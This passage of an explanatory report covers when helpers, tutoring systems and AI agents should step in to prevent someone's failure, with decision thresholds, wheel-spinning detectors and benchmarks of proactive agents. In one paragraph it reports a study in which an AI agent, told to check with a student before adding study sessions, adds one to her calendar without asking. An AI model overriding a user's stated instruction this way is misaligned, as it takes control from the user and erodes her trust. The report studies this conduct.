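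| Gripper (moving balls between rooms) | 3.4 | 4.8 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.2 |
| Zenotravel (flying passengers between cities) | 4.2 | 4.2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.5 |

With a faster, less careful planner, the helper that waited until it was confident was too late in 2.4 to 4.4 cases out of 5, while the early helper was still never too late. But with the better planner, the early helper needed about half an hour of computing on Rovers, which is far too long to warn someone who is walking towards a door. The helper that waited needed 17 seconds.

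The actor was heading for failure in every reported run, so the tests didn't measure false alarms. A helper that always spoke before the actor's first step would also have had a perfect score. On Zenotravel, the early helper came close to doing that.

They also set the cost of failure at only twice the cost of speaking, which is puzzling. At that ratio, the printed rule has the helper speak only when P_F is above 50%, even if the next step is certain to be fatal. The other helper also speaks once P_F passes 50%, so the early helper should never have spoken first. Yet with the better planner, it spoke two to four steps earlier on average. The program they tested must therefore have differed from the rule they printed. The results support warning people early but are weak evidence for this particular rule.

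### Students who get stuck

To measure false alarms, researchers need many attempts by people who would have succeeded anyway. Computer tutors record hundreds of thousands of these. A student practises a skill, such as adding fractions, until the tutor judges that she has mastered it, but some students never reach that point. In 2013, Beck and Gong named this *wheel-spinning*, after a car stuck in snow or mud. In *Considering the influence of prerequisite performance on wheel spinning*, Wan and Beck (2015) counted a student as wheel-spinning on a skill if she had ten practice opportunities without mastering it. This happened in 31% of cases in an algebra tutor and 38% in the mathematics tutor ASSISTments, where a case is one student practising one skill.

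The tutor assumes that the student wants to master the skill, so it doesn't have to infer her goal. Some students only want to finish their homework, and ask for hints until the answer appears. A detector may correctly predict that such a student won't master the skill, but she isn't failing at what she was trying to do.

Many researchers count three correct answers in a row as mastery. By that definition, a student with ten chances who hasn't yet reached mastery and gets her eighth answer wrong can no longer reach it, because she has only two chances left. A useful detector has to warn that she is likely to fail before then.

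Wan and Beck built a detector from ASSISTments records of 7,591 students, with wheel-spinning in about 20% of cases. Its inputs included how many answers the student had got right, how fast she answered and how often she asked for the final hint, which gives the answer away. Given a random wheel-spinning case and a random other case, it would rate the wheel-spinning one as riskier about 88% of the time. Students with the weakest grasp of prerequisite skills were wheel-spinning half the time, compared with a tenth of the time for those with the strongest, but adding data on these skills to the detector hardly improved it.

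*Early detection of wheel spinning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compared six detectors on three sets of records, two from the algebra tutor MATHia and one from a geometry tutor. After four practice steps, the best detector identified 63.5% of the wheel-spinning cases, and 77.2% of its alarms were correct. In the first three steps, almost all the detectors identified fewer than a fifth of the cases, and fewer than a fifth of their alarms were correct. A tutor therefore has only a few steps in which the estimate is useful and there is still time to act on it.

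They also tried a second definition, which counts a student as wheel-spinning if a model's estimate of her chance of getting the next answer right has stopped changing and is still too low. The detectors did better with this definition, but only 14% to 42% of the cases that met at least one of the two definitions met both. Zhang and colleagues also left out students who had stopped practising before the outcome was clear, which a tutor in a classroom can't do.

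A newer study, *Early Detection of Wheel-Spinning in Cognitive Tutors*, used only the sequence of a student's responses. By the fifth practice opportunity, its better model detected about 75% of wheel-spinning cases and was over 70% accurate. Accuracy can be misleading here, because if one case in ten is wheel-spinning, a program that never raises an alarm is 90% accurate. *From Heuristics to Analytics* (2026) forecasts a student's effort and progress over the following week.

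### Predicting the next bad step

In *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020), Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues predict trouble one step at a time. Students build logical proofs in a tutoring program called Deep Thought. The program rejects invalid steps, so the usual problem is wasting time on valid steps that don't help finish the proof.

The researchers first defined which steps show that a student needs help, a property they call *HelpNeed*. They scored every stage of a proof that any of 796 earlier students had reached. A stage scores highly if the students who reached it tended to finish with a short proof. A step is inefficient if it leaves the student with a lower score than she had at the start of the problem. It is slow if it takes longer than three-quarters of earlier students' steps on that problem.

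| | Quick step | Slow step |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient step | No help needed | No help needed |
| Inefficient step | No help needed the first time, but help needed from the second in a row | Help needed |

A single quick, inefficient step may just be a reasonable guess, and a student who is slow to make a good step may be thinking. A helper that treats every pause as a sign of trouble will annoy people. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) gives the example of Codellaborator, a programming assistant that made suggestions when the user was inactive, which some users found disruptive because they were still thinking.

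At the start of each step, the HelpNeed predictor estimates whether the student is about to take one of these bad steps. The researchers trained it to miss few of them, accepting more false alarms. On stages that earlier students had reached, it caught 90% of the bad steps. On new stages it caught 91%, but it ranked a bad step as riskier than a good one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It caught so many bad steps on new stages mainly because it raised so many alarms.

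They then ran a trial with 123 students on a discrete mathematics course, 111 of whom finished. All students could ask for hints during 15 training problems, but one group also got a hint whenever the predictor raised an alarm. Everyone then did five harder problems without hints. The group that had received automatic hints took 18 minutes on average, compared with 29 for the other group. Its proofs were also shorter, though this difference was significant only on a one-sided test.

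The first group had received 34 hints each and the other group only 14, so the benefit may have come from the number of hints rather than their timing. Maniktala and colleagues argue against this with data from earlier terms, when the tutor gave hints at random moments. Students who got more of these hints took longer on the final test. But students who struggle take more steps and so get more random hints, which could explain the result just as well.

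The predictor also ran in the background for the group without automatic hints, which shows what happens when nobody acts on its alarms. These students took 5,327 steps without any hint. The predictor raised 2,018 alarms, of which 761 (38%) were false. It caught 1,257 of the bad steps (79%) and missed 335.

The same count is impossible for students who did get automatic hints. On 1,008 occasions, the predictor raised an alarm, the student got a hint and her step turned out fine. Perhaps the hint helped her, or perhaps she hadn't needed it. The hints also made the predictor worse, because help makes an actor's behaviour a poorer guide to what she would do alone. Students who followed the hints looked more expert than they were, and 12.5% of all steps were bad ones that the predictor missed, compared with 5.6% in the other group.

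### When failure is rare

About 30% of the steps without hints in the comparison group were bad. If bad steps were rarer, a larger share of the alarms would be false, even if the predictor were just as good at telling bad steps from good ones. In the next table, the predictor always catches 79% of bad steps and wrongly flags 20% of good ones.

| Bad steps per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
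|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 237 | 143 | 38% |
| 100 | 79 | 183 | 70% |
| 20 | 16 | 200 | 93% |

If only 20 steps in 1,000 are bad, a predictor that flags 20% of the good steps will raise about 196 false alarms and at most 20 true ones. For half of its alarms to be true, it would have to flag only 1.6% of the good steps.

Real failure rates vary by this much or more. By the three-in-a-row definition, wheel-spinning occurred in 10.2% of cases in Zhang and colleagues' geometry records, but in only 0.56% of cases in one of the algebra sets, where every detector missed nearly all of it. *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (2026) applied a similar rule to samples from two public datasets and found no cases. A review, *Ineffective Learning Behaviors and Their Psychological Mechanisms among Adolescents in Online Learning* (2024), mentions a wheel-spinning model that caught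 79% of cases, just as the HelpNeed predictor caught 79% of bad steps, but only a quarter of the wheel-spinning model's alarms were right.

Using the flag doesn't avoid this problem. Ramírez and Geffner's method needs a prior probability for each goal, and a helper that gives "flag up" and "flag down" equal priors assumes that half the people who walk into the kitchen are about to fail. If only one in fifty is, the helper will raise far too many alarms.

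False alarms matter less if the helper only has to decide whom to help first. *Who to Help?* (Jin, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) studies how teachers who use MATHia make this choice when they can follow their students' progress live on a dashboard called LiveLab. A teacher with time for three students needs to know which three are most at risk, and a detector can rank students well even if most of its alarms are false.

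A helper that watches one person has to decide whether to speak to her. In the last row of the table, P_F is about 7% after an alarm. Even if the next step were certain to be fatal, a helper following the early-warning rule would speak only if failure were at least 14 times as bad as speaking.

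## Deciding when to step in

The man on the bench thinks there is a 30% chance that the woman with the suitcase will miss her flight. Whether he should shout "platform 9!" depends on how much she would lose by missing it, how likely a shout is to prevent that, and how much a shout would bother her if she is only on her way home.

### The basic threshold

If he stays silent, her expected loss is P_F × L, where P_F is the failure probability and L is the loss if she fails. If he intervenes, she bears the cost of the intervention, C, whether or not she needed it, and she may still fail. Write h for the chance that his help works on someone who would otherwise fail. Her expected loss is then C + P_F × (1 − h) × L, so intervening is better when

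P_F × h × L > C

Suppose missing the flight is a loss of 10, shouting is a loss of 1, and a shout works 80% of the time. He should then shout if P_F is above 1 / (0.8 × 10), or 12.5%. At 30%, the expected loss is 3 if he stays silent and 1.6 if he shouts, so he should shout even though she is probably fine. Just above the threshold, warnings are worth giving even though about seven in eight are false alarms.

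Only the ratio of L to C matters, so he just has to judge how many times worse a missed flight is than a needless shout. For a real flight the ratio is probably far more than ten, which would make the threshold much lower.

The threshold for stepping in should be higher when help seldom works. If the station is so noisy that only one shout in ten gets through, the threshold is 100%, and he gains nothing by shouting, however sure he is.

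### Acting, asking or staying silent

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived a threshold of this kind for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and helped schedule meetings. LookOut estimated from the words of each message how likely the user was to want her calendar. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If the probability was high, LookOut opened the calendar by itself. If it was middling, LookOut asked her first, and if it was low, it did nothing.

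Horvitz gives a value to each of four outcomes, since the program may act or not, and the user may want it to or not. The threshold for acting then works out as

harm of acting needlessly / (harm of acting needlessly + benefit of acting when needed)

In the station, a needless shout does a harm of 1. A needed shout also does a harm of 1 but prevents a harm of 8 on average, for a net benefit of 7. Shouting is therefore worthwhile when the probability that it is needed exceeds 1 / (1 + 7), which is again 12.5%.

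These values change with the situation. An unwanted calendar does more harm to a user deep in another task, so the threshold rises. The threshold falls if she has a large screen, because the calendar covers less of her work, or if she is in a hurry and would lose more by doing without the calendar.

To see when asking is best, suppose that the man is unsure only about where the woman is going. If it is the airport, she is certainly at the wrong platform. He can call out "Are you going to the airport?", which costs her 0.4, and add "platform 9!" only if she nods. Her expected losses are then:

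| Chance that she is failing | He stays silent | He asks first | He shouts "platform 9!" at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.30 | 0.49 | 1.06 |
| 12.5% | 1.25 | 0.78 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 3.00 | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| 80% | 8.00 | 2.80 | 2.60 |

Two thresholds now replace the single one at 12.5%. He should stay silent below 5.7%, shout above 60%, and ask in between. Asking works best when he is unsure because it spares her most of the needless warnings and still catches the failure. If asking carried a larger penalty, this middle range would shrink, and at a penalty of 0.875 it would disappear.

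Asking a question has two drawbacks. It takes time, which matters when a train leaves in three minutes, and it demands attention. Horvitz tried to limit the demand on attention in LookOut. If it got no answer after a while, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer if it estimated that the user probably wanted help, or if it detected her saying "hmmm".

A question is also worth much less if the actor doesn't know the answer. If the man asks "Do you need help?", a woman who wrongly believes that her train is on platform 4 will say no. If half of the people who are failing would say no, and he believes them, asking this is the best choice only when P_F is between 11.4% and 13.3%. It is better to ask where she is going, because she knows that even when she is wrong about the platform.

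Acting without asking also lowers a person's trust in the agent if they expect to be asked. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) had 30 people read records of AI agents at work over a simulated week. In one, a language student tells her agent always to check with her before adding a study session to her calendar. On the fourth day it adds one without checking. The session fits her timetable and does no damage. When an agent overstepped like this after behaving as asked, readers' trust in it fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale. When it went back to behaving as asked, their trust rose by only 1.27.

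These people were judging someone else's agent and might feel differently about their own, but the result suggests that C is larger for an assistant than for a stranger on a bench. The student has to decide whether to rely on her agent tomorrow, while the woman will probably never see the man again.

### Microsoft's Office Assistant

The best-known attempt to help people who hadn't asked is the Office Assistant, an animated character in Microsoft Office 97 that many users remember as a paper clip. It grew out of Lumière, a research project that Horvitz and his colleagues started in 1993.

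In *The Lumière Project*, Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) first studied how well human experts could advise people using software. They gave people tasks in Excel and told them that an experimental help system would occasionally offer advice. In fact, experts in another room watched a copy of the screen and typed the advice. Nobody had told the experts what the tasks were.

The experts could often work out what a user was trying to do, sometimes after a long period of confusion, but they were usually unsure. Bad advice was harmful because users took it seriously, even though they thought it came from an experimental system, and tried out whatever feature it mentioned. The expert then saw the user working with that feature, concluded that the guess had been right, and sent more advice of the same kind. With practice the experts offered less advice, broke it into small steps, and began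 it with phrases such as "if you are trying to do x".

In the same way, the woman at the station might turn towards platform 9 just because she believed the man, even if she wasn't going to the airport.

The researchers then built a program that checked for signs of trouble, such as opening one menu after another, undoing a recent action, or stopping suddenly after a burst of work. No single sign is conclusive, so the program combined them to estimate what the user might need and how likely she was to welcome an interruption.

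Horvitz's web page *Lumiere Project* describes how the prototypes used that estimate. When the estimate passed a threshold, a small window appeared with a suggestion. The user could keep typing, and if she ignored the window, it displayed an apology and closed. She could set the threshold herself with a slider in the window that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more".

Office 97 left this part out. It used Lumière's methods to interpret users' questions in light of what they had been doing, but only after they asked for help. A fairly simple set of rules decided when the character popped up with a tip. Horvitz recalls that the researchers worried about this plan because they expected the tips to distract people. The 1998 paper calls Lumière the basis for the Assistant, but Microsoft's page about the paper, *The Lumiere Project*, says only that it was the basis for "components of" the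 Assistant.

The Assistant's reputation for interrupting at the wrong moment isn't evidence for or against using a threshold. The public never got to compare the two designs, and the account of what Microsoft cut comes from the person who led the work on it.

### The value of waiting

A helper can usually keep watching before deciding whether to step in, although the basic rule assumes the choice is to help now or not at all. Suppose the woman is running down to the underpass. If the man waits a few seconds, he will see which stairs she comes up and know whether she is failing, but she will be further away and have less time to change platforms.

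If P_F is 30% and he shouts now, her expected loss is 1.6, as before. If he waits, she loses nothing in the 70% of cases where she is fine. In the other 30%, he shouts late. If a late shout works 70% of the time, her expected loss is 0.3 × (1 + 0.3 × 10), or 1.2, so he should wait. If it works only half the time, her expected loss is 1.8, so he should shout now.

| Chance that a late shout works | He should shout now if P_F is above |
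|---|---|
| 80%, the same as now | 100% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 0% | 12.5% |

If help will work just as well later, the helper should wait until he is certain it is needed. The less it would achieve later, the less certain he has to be, down to the basic threshold, which applies when this is his last chance to help. In the kitchen with the oil spill, that point comes once the actor has reached the door.

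In the table, we assume that he will learn everything by waiting. If a pillar hides the stairs, he will learn nothing by waiting, and his help will be less effective. Waiting is also pointless if he would shout whatever he saw, because more information is useful only if it might change what he does.

Help can also be more welcome later, even if the helper learns nothing in the meantime. Horvitz recorded how long people spent on an email before they opened the calendar themselves. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers to match. In a study of 30 people by Oh and colleagues, participants accepted the agent's work in only 26.7% of responses when it was correct but competed with what they were already doing. When the agent did the work overnight, they accepted it in 97.8% of responses, even though it needed correcting in the morning. This is a good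 reason for an assistant to put off drafting a summary, but morning is often too late for someone who is failing.

### Mistakes that can be undone

The threshold depends heavily on what the actor can undo. If another airport train leaves in ten minutes, the woman can board the wrong train, notice, get off at the next stop and still catch her flight. The loss from missing this train might then be 2 instead of 10. The threshold would rise from 12.5% to 62.5%, and the man should usually let her find out for herself.

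It also matters whether she can recover from bad advice. Suppose the local train on platform 4 is the last one of the night. If she is going home and trusts a stranger's shout without thinking, she may run to platform 9 and be stuck in the city until morning. If a needless warning causes a harm of 7 instead of 1, and missing the flight is still a loss of 10, the threshold is 7 / (7 + 7), or 50%.

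A helper should step in early when the actor's mistake would be permanent and the helper's own would be easy to undo. He should hold back when she can easily recover from her mistake but not from his. When both mistakes would be permanent, neither acting nor waiting is safe, and quickly asking her where she is going is very useful.

### Assistance with a hidden goal

A helper may have many chances to act during one attempt, and what he does at each affects what he can do and learn later. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) therefore treats the whole attempt as a single decision problem. The actor picks a goal at the start and keeps it. The helper sees everything except the goal. They take turns, and on his turn the helper can act or do nothing. He tries to minimise the expected cost of the whole attempt.

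If the helper knew the actor's goal, choosing his actions would be ordinary planning. Because he doesn't, his best action depends on everything she has done so far, and an exact strategy has to include a response to everything she might do next. In one of Fern and colleagues' games, the actor has nine possible actions and the helper has five, so ten turns each can play out in about 34 million billion ways.

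Clever methods can avoid checking every possibility, but probably not in all cases. Fern and Tadepalli showed in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010) that choosing the best way to help an agent whose goal is unknown is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable result. It is therefore among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method for such problems is always fast.

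The proof relies on strange tasks in which the actor moves at random and reveals nothing about her goal until the end. Most people's actions reveal their goals much sooner. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), the longer version of the work, therefore examines when a helper can do well by looking only one step ahead.

They prove that he can if the actor is competent, she always accepts help that suits her goal, and unsuitable help does her no harm. For example, she may have to open a door to enter each room of a building, and he can open one for her before each step. Each time, he adds up, for each door, the probabilities of the goals for which it would be a good choice, leaving out any that her actions have ruled out. He then opens the door with the highest total.

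Every time she ignores his door and opens another, the total probability of the goals still possible falls by at least half. If the goals that suit his door held at least half of the probability, her choice rules them all out. If they held less than half, so did the goals that suit her door, because he picked the door with the highest total, and only the goals that suit her door remain. With 16 equally likely goals, he can therefore open at most four wrong doors, however long the walk, while a helper who knew her goal would open none. Fern and colleagues show that, for some tasks, no strategy can average fewer mistakes than half this limit.

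Twelve graduate students played a game like this with a helper that used a similar one-step method. The helper cut the number of actions by slightly more than half, compared with the fewest an unaided player would need. A helper that opened doors at random would have cut the number by 25%, and one that knew the goal would have cut it by 78%. In simulations, looking further ahead increased the reduction from 54% to 62%, but the helper then took 2.6 seconds per move instead of 0.03.

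In this game the helper always opened a door, because opening the wrong one did no harm. In a second game, described in an early version of Fern and colleagues' study, the same 12 people cooked dishes from recipes while the helper fetched ingredients. If it fetched the wrong one, the player had to put it back, so the helper often waited, and players still had to do about 60% of the work. Many of the recipes also shared ingredients, which made the recipes harder to tell apart.

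The guarantee for looking one step ahead doesn't extend to most of the failures in this report, because it assumes that unsuitable help does no harm and that the actor is competent. If unsuitable help does no harm, the helper has no reason to hold back. A competent actor will reach her goal anyway, so he can only save her effort. When a failing actor ignores a door the helper has opened for her, her goal may still be behind it.

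A helper that looks only one step ahead is also bad at asking questions. The method in these games assumes that all doubt about the goal will disappear after the next step, so it rates asking as not worthwhile. Fern and colleagues expect that looking a little further ahead would fix this, but they didn't include questions in their experiments.

### How well AI systems judge the moment

In many recent assistants, a language model reads a record of the user's activity and decides whether to offer help, without using an explicit threshold.

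*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang et al., 2026) tested this on more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students. The recordings contain 28,528 events, and in about a quarter of them the user was using an AI system. A model was given the previous five minutes of activity and had to predict whether the user was about to turn to an AI system. The test compared moments when users did this with similar moments when they didn't, and guessing would have been right about half the time.

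The best model without extra training, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 64.4% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B scored between 41% and 60%, depending on their instructions, and most offered help far too often. Training on just 741 real examples raised Llama-3.1-8B from 57.3% to 74.0%. The same number of artificial examples raised it to only 62.1%, perhaps because real people make requests in bursts, which language models don't reproduce when they invent a user's day.

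But this test measures when people ask for help, not when they are failing. A student may ask an AI system to translate a page she could have read herself. The woman on platform 4 wouldn't ask anyone for help, so a model that had learned perfectly from people like her would leave her alone.

A language model may not be the best tool for deciding when to step in. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, trained a much smaller model on a network that links each of the user's actions to the files, programs and web pages involved. The network makes it easy to see, for example, that the user keeps returning to the same file. Given a moment that called for help and one that didn't, the small model rated the right one higher 74% of the time, compared with 67% for the best language model tested. It took 11 milliseconds per decision, which matters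 for a program that has to decide all day. But the language models it beat were small versions of Qwen3, so a leading model might still do better.

Liu and colleagues then used their model to control 14 language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which wrote the suggestions. All 14 improved, by an average of 16.7 points on a 100-point score that penalises both bad suggestions and missed opportunities. Better timing explains only a little of this improvement. When the language models made a suggestion at every event but still received the small model's list of relevant files and pages, they scored 3.2 points lower. Replacing that list with unrelated items lowered their scores by 8.6 points.

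Newer models still struggle to decide what should wait. In September 2026, Oh and colleagues tested nine models in Proactivity-Gym, where an AI agent assists a simulated user for seven to ten simulated days. One score measures whether the agent does urgent work first and puts off work that would compete with the user's own. Claude Opus 5 scored 51.7%, and the other eight, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, all scored below 20%. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for the main tests, but GPT-5.6 Sol still fell well short with it on.

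The test closest to the problem of the man on the bench is *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026). A robot watches people in a simulated home, some of whom are wrong about where things are. In one scene, David doesn't know that the apple he will want is in the refrigerator. The robot has to stay silent while his mistake makes no difference, then bring him the apple once he looks for it and can't find it. In other scenes nobody has a false belief, but the robot has to notice that someone keeps failing at a task and finish it for them.

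It is sensible to wait until the actor gets stuck if they would only lose a few seconds looking in the wrong place, but not if they could slip on oil on the kitchen floor. A robot could therefore do perfectly in MindHelper without learning to recognise the failures that call for an early warning.

Even so, the models did badly. Zhang and colleagues connected nine of them directly to the simulated homes: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, three sizes of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5-8B, and the video models Video-R1, OneThinker and VideoAuto-R1. No model stepped in at the right time in more than 12.05% of the cases where someone needed help, and none completed more than 3.80% of the tasks.

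These models mainly failed by doing nothing, unlike most of the models in ProAgentBench. GPT-5.4 correctly stayed silent 99.51% of the time when nobody needed help, but it stepped in on time only 10.59% of the time when someone did. OneThinker never stepped in, yet it scored 50% on the average of the two rates, only five points below GPT-5.4.

Zhang and colleagues' system, MindClaw, keeps one list of where things are and another of where each person thinks those things are. It steps in only when a difference between the lists is holding someone up or when someone can't achieve a goal alone. It intervened at the right time in 36.63% of the cases where someone needed help (35.71% in the paper's detailed results), and it almost never intervened when nobody did. Without the lists, it completed none of the tasks.

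With them, it completed 14.36%, so it often stepped in at the right time but didn't solve the problem. On average, it got fewer than 6% of the required actions right.

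## Matching the help to the cause of the failure

A helper who steps in at the right moment can still do the wrong thing. Suppose the woman with the suitcase is about to miss the airport train. Shouting "platform 9!" will help her catch it if she has the wrong platform in mind, but will only annoy her if she knows the platform and can't get her suitcase up the stairs.

### Six ways to miss a flight

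| What is wrong | How she is failing | Help that fits | Help that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | She thinks the airport train leaves from platform 4. | A fact: "It leaves from platform 9." | Carrying her suitcase, which gets her to the wrong platform sooner |
| Too little ability | She can't lift her suitcase up the stairs to platform 9. | The missing step: carrying it up for her | Telling her the platform, which she knows |
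| Short-sighted planning | She is hurrying past the only ticket machine and hasn't thought about the ticket gate upstairs. | A warning while she is still near the machine | Carrying her suitcase upstairs, which gives her further to come back |
| Slip | She means to press "Airport" on the ticket machine and hits "Harbour". | A chance to undo it: pointing out the cancel button | Explaining which ticket she needs |
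| Obstacle | A cleaner's trolley blocks the stairs. | Moving the trolley | Warning her that the train is about to leave |
| Confused goal | She has mixed up today's flight with next week's, which leaves from a different airport. | A question: "Which flight are you on?" | Hurrying her onto the train |

The woman without a ticket already knows she needs one at the gate, so a warning helps by reminding her in time. The woman with the wrong airport in mind needs a question, because the man doesn't know her flight either but she can check her booking.

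Several of the mismatches are worse than useless. If the man carries her suitcase to platform 4, he is helping her to fail. The threshold for stepping in therefore depends on the cause as well. It included h, the chance that help works on someone who would otherwise fail, and h differs from one kind of help to another:

h = the sum over all causes of P(cause | she is failing) × P(this help works | cause)

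Say the man thinks that if she is failing, there is a 70% chance she has the wrong platform and a 30% chance she can't manage the suitcase. A shout works 80% of the time if the problem is the platform and never if it is the suitcase, so h is 0.56. Offering to carry the suitcase works 90% of the time if the problem is the suitcase and never if it is the platform, so h is 0.27. With a failure probability of 30% and a loss of 10, the shout prevents an expected loss of 1.68 and the offer prevents 0.81. If either causes her a loss of 1, he should shout. But if he sees her stop at the foot of the right stairs and tug at the suitcase's handle, he should offer to carry the suitcase.

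The cause of a failure can be harder to see than the goal. People who watched failing actors in Alanqary and colleagues' experiments usually knew what the actor wanted, but seldom recognised when the actor had slipped. One useful clue is who else has failed. Gweon and Schulz (2011), in *16-Month-Olds Rationally Infer Causes of Failed Actions*, showed infants two adults pressing a button on a toy that was supposed to play music. For some infants, the toy always worked for one adult and never for the other, so success seemed to depend on the person. For others, it worked once and failed once for each adult, so the toy seemed faulty. The infants then tried the toy, and it didn't work. Those with reason to blame themselves tended to hand it to a parent, while those with reason to blame the toy tended to reach for another one.

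These infants were explaining their own failures, but a helper can reason about someone else's in the same way. If the ticket machine has just failed for three other people, the woman needs a different machine rather than instructions on using this one.

### The smallest set of facts that will do

A person can hold many false beliefs at once, and a helper who corrects all of them will waste her time. Suppose the woman wrongly believes that the airport train leaves from platform 4, that the ticket machine by the entrance works, that the lift to platform 9 is running and that the café is open. Her belief about the café can't make her miss the train, so the man needn't mention it.

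Caglar and Sreedharan, who devised the kitchen example, call what he does need to mention *minimal intervention information*. This is the smallest set of corrections to the actor's beliefs that would make every plan she thinks will work actually work. Each correction must be true, and either adds a fact she lacks or removes a false belief.

To find this set, their program tries adding different corrections to the actor's beliefs. For each one, it searches for a plan that she would then expect to reach her goal but that would fail in the real world. If no such plan exists, the correction is sufficient. The program looks for the smallest sufficient correction.

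As the actor moves, she rules out some of her possible plans, so the set of facts she needs to be told can shrink but never needs to grow. When the woman enters the station, the man has to tell her about the platform, the machine and the lift. Once she has bought a ticket from another machine, he only has to tell her about the platform and the lift. He can therefore prepare a message at the start that will be enough for the whole attempt, or wait and give a shorter one.

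Caglar and Sreedharan measured this in three of their planning puzzles. In Rovers and Elevator, the set shrank as the helper saw more, with the largest drop in Rovers. In Gripper, it stayed the same size, perhaps because Gripper has so few rules that getting any of them wrong ruins a plan. Finding the set took more than four and a half minutes on average, so a helper that had to act quickly would need to prepare it in advance.

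The definition only requires that the actor has no failing plan left, so she may be left with no plan at all. Suppose the woman is walking to ticket machine A, which is broken, and wrongly believes that machine B is broken. Telling her "Machine A is broken" meets the definition, since she then has no plan that could fail. But she will think she can't buy a ticket, and may go home. To get her to the airport, he also has to tell her that machine B works, which makes the message longer than the minimum. A better definition would require that she is left with at least one working plan whenever one exists.

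### Toddlers and a mistaken adult

A helper can correct an agent's false belief only if the helper realises that the agent has one. *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm* (Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2009) tested whether toddlers take such beliefs into account. A man put a toy in one of two boxes. An assistant then moved it to the other box and locked both boxes, which the child knew how to unlock. In one version the man was out of the room during the move, and in the other he watched it. He then tried and failed to open the first box, which was now empty.

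The man does the same thing in both versions but needs different help. If he saw the toy move, he must want the empty box open for some other reason, so the child should open it. If he didn't, he is probably looking for his toy, and the child should go to the other box. At 18 months, the help children gave differed between the versions in this way. At 16 months, the results pointed in the same direction but were less clear.

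*Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind* (Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues, 2018) found a similar difference among 28 children aged 18 to 32 months but disputes what it means. Cognition and Culture's *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?* explains that young children may make sense of actions through facts about the world instead of beliefs. A man who comes back to a toy he left behind has a good reason to go wherever the toy is, so a child could take him there without thinking that he is mistaken. *Calling for Careful Designs for the Evaluation of Interactive Behavioral Measures* (Buttelmann, 2017) responds to another critic, Allen, who argues that the children were reacting to the social situation and not to what the man believed.

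Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success. Crivello and Poulin-Dubois reported in 2018 that they had failed to replicate it. *Actions do not speak louder than words* calls the original finding "at least partially replicable" but doubts that the task measures whether children keep track of beliefs.

Related tests have also replicated poorly. In Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, 160 two-year-olds watched a scene in which they could predict what a mistaken person would do next. Only about half looked at the right place, even though two of the original researchers helped run the study. That test measures where children look, so the result doesn't refute the helping result, but it weakens the wider case that toddlers understand false beliefs. *Do infants understand false beliefs?* (Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy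 and colleagues, 2018) answers "We don't know yet", which still seems fair.

### Doing the step she can't

Information won't help someone who can't lift her suitcase. The helper has to act, ideally doing only the part she can't do. *Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated household robot trained to help in this way. The robot estimates the actor's goal and six limits on her abilities, such as how high she can reach and how much she can lift. If she is making coffee and can manage everything except reaching the cup, the robot should fetch only the cup.

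During training, the robot gained 20 points for completing one of the actor's goals but lost 30 if she could have done it alone. It did better overall than the other helpers that had to infer her goals. But the penalty is only a proxy for how people feel about unwanted help, since Cao and colleagues didn't ask anyone. The final tests also left out cases in which the actor could finish the whole task herself, so they didn't measure whether the robot would leave her alone in those cases.

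### Opening the right door

Shen and colleagues built a helper that removes obstacles and, unlike the actor it helps, can walk through walls. It cut one actor's path from 17 steps to 11 by fetching a blue key and opening the locked door between her and a red goal.

The helper divides the work into *subtasks*, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door. To infer her goal, it first compares her path with the shortest route to each subtask she might do next. It then checks how well each of these subtasks fits the shortest series of subtasks for each goal. When a door opens, she may change her plan, so the helper starts a new comparison from its current probabilities.

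It then calculates how many steps she could expect to save if it did a subtask for her:

expected saving = the sum over all goals of P(goal) × (steps she needs now − steps she would need afterwards)

Suppose the red goal has a probability of 80%. Opening the blue door saves her 6 steps on the way there. If it saves none on the way to the other goal, its expected saving is 4.8 steps. If opening a different door would save 8 steps, but only on the way to the other goal, its expected saving is 1.6 steps. Picking up the blue key saves nothing by itself, so the helper assigns the key the saving from the door it opens.

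The helper starts on the subtask with the largest expected saving and recalculates after every step. It ignores its own walking distance, so it may set off for a door that the actor will reach first.

Shen and colleagues compared five helpers on 500 tasks in buildings with 9 to 25 rooms. The table shows how many steps each saved on average:

| Helper | 2 goals | 3 goals | 4 goals | 5 goals | 6 goals | All tasks | Tasks in which it saved any steps |
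|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the nearest key to the nearest door | 1.9 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 4.1 | – |
| Calculates savings but treats all goals as equally likely | 13.3 | 6.3 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 45% |
| Settles on the likeliest goal after six actions | 11.4 | 6.8 | 13.8 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 9.9 | 58% |
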